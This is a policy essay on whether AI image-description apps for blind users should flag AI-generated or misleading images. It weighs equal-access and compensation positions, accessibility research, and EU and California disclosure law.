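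The app would give a stakes-based flag without being asked when a mistake could harm the user, such as when a picture accompanies a request for money. Blind people already decide which descriptions to check based on the stakes, for example by asking a sighted person about medicines. But the app may misjudge the stakes. It might recognise an appeal for donations but miss a picture that persuades someone not to travel to a hospital. It would also have to read the surrounding message, which some users may not want.

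None of these studies compared the three approaches, but the approaches can be combined. A describer could always start with a short flag when it finds strong evidence that an image is AI-generated or that editing changed the scene, or when it finds an earlier copy that contradicts the post. It could mention weaker evidence unprompted only when the stakes seem high, and it should give every result to anyone who asks. This is less strict than Microsoft's advice to consider showing the public only high-confidence results.

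If the describer found a watermark in the flood picture, the user might hear:

> Made or edited with AI: brown water floods a hospital corridor and reaches the mattresses of two empty beds.

A user who asked why could then hear:

> Google's check found a hidden watermark. It can't show how much of the picture AI changed, or whether the hospital flooded.

If the describer's only evidence were a detector's flag, it would start with the ordinary description. It could then add, "This may be AI-generated. Check with the hospital before you give," because the post asks for donations. If the same picture came with no request for money and no claim about a real event, the describer could leave out the warning unless the user asked.

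## Equal access or extra warnings

A describer that warns about the flood picture's hidden watermark tells the listener something a sighted person couldn't learn by looking at the picture. Whether it should do so depends partly on whether its job is to describe what a sighted person would see or to help the listener decide what to believe.

There are four main positions. Under equal access, the describer tells the listener everything a sighted viewer gets, including visible oddities and labels, but doesn't judge whether the image is real. Under compensation, the describer adds evidence, because blind people lack some of the clues and checks that sighted people have. Under universal provision, everyone gets the same authenticity check, and the describer passes on the result. Under user choice, each listener decides how much to hear, so this position could produce any of the answers in this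 table.

| Position | Version A, the synthetic image | Version B, water added to a real corridor | Version C, an old photo of another flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Visible clues, such as gibberish on the ward sign, and any label on the post | Visible clues, such as a missing reflection, and any label | The scene and any label |
| Compensation | Also a hidden watermark, if the describer finds one | Also a watermark or edit record | Also the date of an earlier copy |
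| Universal provision | The result of an AI check that sighted people get too | The same, though the check would miss water painted by hand | Nothing, unless the shared check also looks for old photos |

### Descriptions without a verdict

The argument for equal access is that respecting blind people means describing what a picture shows and letting them make up their own minds about it, as sighted people do. A warning given only to blind people implies that they are easier to fool, which hardly any research has tested. It also relies on the describer to decide whether an image is fake or misleading, and blind people have fewer ways to catch its mistakes.

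Some participants in the earlier studies held parts of this view. One screen reader user in Das and colleagues' study wanted alt text to describe everything visible, and another thought that attributing a strange hand to AI was only an opinion. A participant interviewed by Ide and colleagues did not think disclosure was the purpose of alt text.

Equal access still requires a describer to mention visible signs that an image is AI-generated, such as a generator's logo in the corner or an AI label above the post, because a sighted viewer may notice them.

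It is also hard to describe a picture without judging anything. A sighted person may or may not look at the nurse's hand, but a describer has to decide whether to mention her sixth finger. A listener who hears about the finger will reasonably assume it matters. Even calling the image a photo is a judgement, which would be wrong for version A.

### Rules that describers already follow

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, require a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose" of an image. A magnifying-glass icon that starts a search should therefore have the alt text "Search". *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) summarises the advice for richer images, which is to give the most important information that a viewer would get from the image but not from the surrounding text.

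WCAG's requirement that alt text serve an equivalent purpose works best when the publisher is honest. The person who posted the fake flood picture wants readers to believe that the hospital flooded, so alt text that served the same purpose would deceive blind readers too. A describer app doesn't have to serve the publisher's purpose, because the listener chose it. If the listener wants to know what happened at the hospital, evidence that the picture is synthetic is among the most important things the app could mention.

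Audio description, the narration of films and plays for blind audiences, has a stricter rule against interpretation. The American Council of the Blind, a membership organisation, summarises the rule in its published guidelines as "what you see is what you say". Under this rule, a describer should mention a man's clenched fists and let the audience work out that he is angry.

In "Audio Description Described" (2016), Georgina Kleege, a blind writer and literary scholar, questioned whether this kind of neutrality is possible. Describers decide what to leave out, and the choice of narrator can also draw criticism. Bennett and colleagues mention objections to the use of a white British narrator for *Black Panther*.

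For the flood picture, the rule would allow "the letters on the ward sign don't form words" but not "this looks AI-generated". A watermark result is different from both because it comes from a test, not from interpreting the picture. The rule is therefore only a weak reason to withhold a watermark result, though it is a good reason to withhold a model's guess that an image is AI-generated.

The rule also suits thrillers better than news. Naming the murderer early would spoil the story for the audience, but nobody benefits from learning late that a disaster appeal is fake.

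### What blind people want described

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images in seven settings, including news sites, social networks, shops and dating apps. Participants discussed images they found in sites or documents on their own phones. They wanted different things from a description depending on where the image was, so the researchers recommended fitting descriptions to the setting.

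None of the descriptions participants came across on news sites told them enough to understand what was in the image. One person was not worried, saying, "I'm sure the article will tell me what the image was." Relying on the surrounding text is sensible when reading a newspaper, but in the flood post that text may be the false part.

Older advice has the same weakness. Stangl and colleagues cite a 2005 study that recommended describing an image's purpose, objects and people, activities, location, colours and emotion. The list omits the image's origin but includes its location, so a describer that took version C's location from the post would repeat the false claim in its own words.

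The interviews took place before realistic AI image generators were common, so they can't show how much people would want to hear about fakes. But they support judging a picture in a news post differently from one in a dating profile.

Describing people raises a similar problem, because a describer often can't confirm someone's race, gender or disability from a photograph. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Participants wanted more information about people's appearance than they were getting, but were wary of having it in every description. They thought the right words depended on what the describer knew about the person's identity.

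The same approach works for an image's origin. A describer can report what a signed record shows, and if a hand in the image looks strange, it can describe the hand without saying why it looks that way.

Bennett and colleagues also report that people in Stangl's research disagreed about descriptions of race. Some wanted race mentioned when an image was about social justice, some wanted it mentioned every time as part of basic access, and others doubted that a describer could judge it accurately. People could reasonably disagree in the same three ways about mentioning signs that an image was made with AI.

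Describers were already making judgements they couldn't confirm when Bennett and colleagues wrote. Seeing AI, for example, gave users estimates of the age and gender of people in their photos. This weakens the claim that describers never make judgements, but guesses can still be harmful. Bennett and colleagues wanted companies to be more accountable, so that blind people would not have to rely on potentially harmful tools for access.

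Describing a picture's origin differs from describing a person's identity. A person can tell a describer how they identify, and a wrong guess may insult them. A picture's origin is a fact about how someone made it, which a signed record may settle. A wrong guess about origin harms the photographer and anyone who needed the photo as evidence.

### What extra warnings would make up for

Supporters of compensation can accept all of this and still argue that giving blind and sighted users the same words doesn't give them the same understanding, because a blind person may have only one paragraph from one describer.

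Ten of the 28 participants in Stangl and colleagues' study had never seen an image. "The reflection is missing" may convey less to them than to someone who went blind at 40.

The earlier proposals for audible warnings on TikTok and caption notes about distorted voices rely on this idea, although neither includes the full argument. Ide and colleagues note that the standard logo for Content Credentials is visual and that automated descriptions rarely mention an image's origin.

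But if compensation means replacing what a sighted viewer would have noticed, it may justify very little. In the earlier test with sensitive scenes, a sighted viewer's suspicion multiplied the odds that a picture was fake by only about 1.9. If one picture in 20 is fake, such suspicion raises the chance from 5% to about 9%. In the earlier illustration, a detector's flag raised the chance to 49% and a watermark raised it to 95%.

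A describer that reported a watermark result or the date of an earlier copy would give a blind listener much better evidence than most sighted viewers get from looking. For version C, sighted viewers get almost no clues from looking, so the loss of visual clues is a weak reason to add either result.

Blind people are at a disadvantage because they can't spot a label at a glance or check a warning by looking at the image. A describer can partly make up for this by reading out the label, comparing the pictures and naming evidence that someone else can check.

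A better argument for warnings is that a description gives the listener a reason to believe what it describes. If a describer states that brown water floods a corridor, it should also disclose any strong evidence to the contrary, however good or bad sighted people are at spotting fakes. Neutral wording such as "an image showing" would meet some of this responsibility, but a describer that has found a watermark should still mention it.

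This argument is also a reply to much of the objection that warnings are paternalistic. Reporting a watermark leaves the decision with the listener. Advice such as "Check with the hospital before you give" is harder to defend, particularly if sighted donors don't get it. It may still be worth giving when a mistake could cost someone money, but the listener should be able to turn it off.

### Giving everyone the same check

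Giving everyone the same warnings avoids treating blind people as a special case. If sighted people also see a notice that AI made the flood picture, a describer can read it aloud without implying anything about blind people's judgement. More people can also catch mistakes. If a platform wrongly labels the nurse's genuine photo, she can complain and sighted readers can point out the error. That may never happen if a describer makes the same mistake privately to one listener.

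The EU and California have written parts of this position into law, but their labelling rules focus on AI and so would not expose version C.

Letting users choose how much a describer says fits best with what Stangl's and Bennett's participants wanted, since they disagreed with one another and wanted different details in different settings. It also respects someone who has heard enough about AI and wants only the scene described. But the developer still has to pick a default and decide which checks the describer should be able to make, because users can't choose to hear a watermark result if the app has no decoder.

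### Who must disclose an AI image in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty to disclose between the companies that make AI tools and the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who belongs to each group. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

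| Who | What Article 50 requires |
|---|---|
| The company behind an image generator | Mark its output in machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark |
| A business or public body that uses AI to make a deep fake | Label it, at the latest when someone first encounters it |
| A private person who makes and posts a deep fake | Nothing |
| A platform that only hosts the image | Nothing, though the Commission encourages it to keep marks and help people detect AI |
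| The maker of a describer | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, if it holds a two-way exchange with them and this isn't obvious |

The Act leaves a large gap for private people. In its question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission treats posting a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity as outside the Act. Someone who regularly made money from fake disaster appeals would count as a professional user, but a person who posted one appeal might not. Fraud law would still apply. A fraudster is unlikely to obey a labelling rule anyway, so the generator's mark matters more for the flood picture than the poster's duty to label it.

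The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment gave companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add marks and a way to detect them. Nobody has to mark pictures made before 2 August, so older fakes can keep circulating unmarked. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

The Act requires companies to inform people by the time of their "first interaction or exposure". For a publisher's label, that means people should be able to notice it without a special tool when they first encounter the image. For a generator's hidden mark, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean when someone opens the detection tool to verify the image. A blind person who suspects nothing has no reason to open the tool, so the mark doesn't inform them.

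A more useful rule for describers requires generator companies to use public, industry-standard detection methods where these exist. The Commission wants any third party to be able to build these methods into its own software and, ideally, run them on the user's device. Watermarks have no such standard yet, so companies can use their own tools to detect them.

About 190 organisations had signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signatories must offer free detection, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. Signatories must also state whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, which a describer needs to know to word a warning accurately.

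The code guarantees unlimited free checks to journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations, among others. An organisation run by blind people would probably qualify. A company with a commercial describer app is not on the list, so the owner of an image generator could apparently limit how many pictures that company checks.

The code treats detectors that assess an image without relying on a mark as optional. They were not considered mature enough to meet the Act's standards, and companies may restrict their results to verified experts. A blind person could therefore have a right to the result of a watermark check but not to a detector's result for the same image.

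### Making the label accessible

Article 50, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires the disclosure to "conform to the applicable accessibility requirements". The word "applicable" limits this clause, which the European Commission reads as a reminder of existing accessibility law rather than a new requirement.

Two EU directives contain most of the relevant accessibility requirements. The Web Accessibility Directive covers public bodies' websites and apps. The European Accessibility Act covers a list of consumer products and services, including smartphones, banking and online shopping. Social networks as such are not on the list, but parts of them, such as messaging or shops, may be covered. Whether a publisher must make its AI label work with a screen reader can therefore depend on what kind of service it runs.

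The same guidelines also give a blind person a reason to object to an inaccessible label. They interpret the Act's requirement that information be "clear" to mean that it must be noticeable, easy to understand and accessible to the people concerned, including disabled people. They also reject labels that are easy to miss, such as those buried in menus. A publisher could reply that Article 50 adds no accessibility duties of its own. The two passages support different conclusions, and a court may eventually have to decide between them.

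The code is clearer, and requires publishers who sign it to make labels compatible with screen readers and detectable by assistive technology, in line with accessibility law. Its standard label is an icon with the letters "AI", normally embedded in the image, for example in the top right corner.

An icon inside the image is useful to a describer because screenshots preserve it. The developer should tell the model to mention the icon whenever it appears.

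Publishers also have to decide whether an image could deceive people. The Commission asks them to consider the whole likely audience, including children, older people and people who know less about AI. It doesn't mention people who rely on descriptions, but the same reasoning could apply to them, because a glossy flood scene that looks artificial to every sighted reader may seem real when described in words.

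### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and lawmakers soon rewrote much of it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September and applied immediately. The act had covered only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system and makes it publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions.

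The earlier version, as summarised by the California Legislature, required a covered company to provide a free tool that could show whether its own system had made or altered an image. SB 1000 renames this an AI "disclosure verification tool", according to a California Assembly analysis. The new name is less likely to mislead people, because a tool that looks for one company's marks can't detect AI images in general.

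SB 1000 may also have made AI images harder to recognise by sight. While the bill was pending, TechInformed reported that it would remove the optional visible disclosure and let companies use third-party verification tools. With fewer visible labels, describers would depend more on software that reads hidden marks.

According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), rules due in January 2027 will require large platforms to show whether an image's standard provenance data indicates AI use, which system or device it names and whether it has a digital signature. If platforms provide this information as properly coded text, a screen reader could read it without help from a describer. Duties for camera makers are due in 2028.

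US accessibility law might help when a label exists but a screen reader can't read it. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires covered businesses to communicate effectively with disabled customers, although courts disagree about how far this applies to online-only businesses. It would be much harder to use the law to make a business investigate a picture and create a label that sighted customers don't have.

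### Whether the describer has a duty of its own

Neither Article 50 nor the California rules described above appear to require a describer to tell a blind person that an image is AI-generated. Morrison Foerster also mentions a California exemption for assistive technology, which may exempt some describers from that act entirely.

In the EU, a describer that lets people ask questions, such as Be My AI, probably has to make clear that it is an AI system, but this duty doesn't cover the picture it describes. The Commission exempts AI-written alt text and image captions from machine-readable marking. Longer descriptions might need a mark, but the mark would show only that AI wrote the words.

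Article 50 requires Google to mark pictures from its generators and make the marks detectable, but it doesn't require TalkBack, Google's screen reader, to mention those marks when it describes the pictures. Google could therefore comply fully even if TalkBack described a flood scene from Google's own generator without saying it was AI-generated.

General consumer law might apply to some describers. The Commission notes that EU law prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a service's main characteristics. A company could violate that law if it advertised that its describer warned users about fakes but the app never checked for them. The legal risk is lower for a company that makes no such promise.

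The Commission also encourages businesses that pass on other people's content to make sure its final recipients can learn when AI made it. A describer arguably passes on content when it turns a post's picture into speech. But this encouragement isn't legally binding, and the guidelines don't discuss describers in this role.

One part of the code comes closer, requiring signatories that use AI to transform an image to make their best efforts to keep any metadata marks the original carried. The rule is plainly meant for files, and the code acknowledges that ordinary text can't hold metadata. But describing an image is a way of transforming it, and a spoken sentence can give the user the same information as the mark.

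Lawmakers could turn that into a narrow duty for describers to report any visible labels in their input and any hidden marks that their developers can reasonably check, unless the listener has turned these reports off. Describers would not have to guess whether an unmarked picture was fake. This rule would satisfy equal access for visible labels and universal provision for hidden marks, but version C would still depend on developers choosing to search for an earlier copy of the image.
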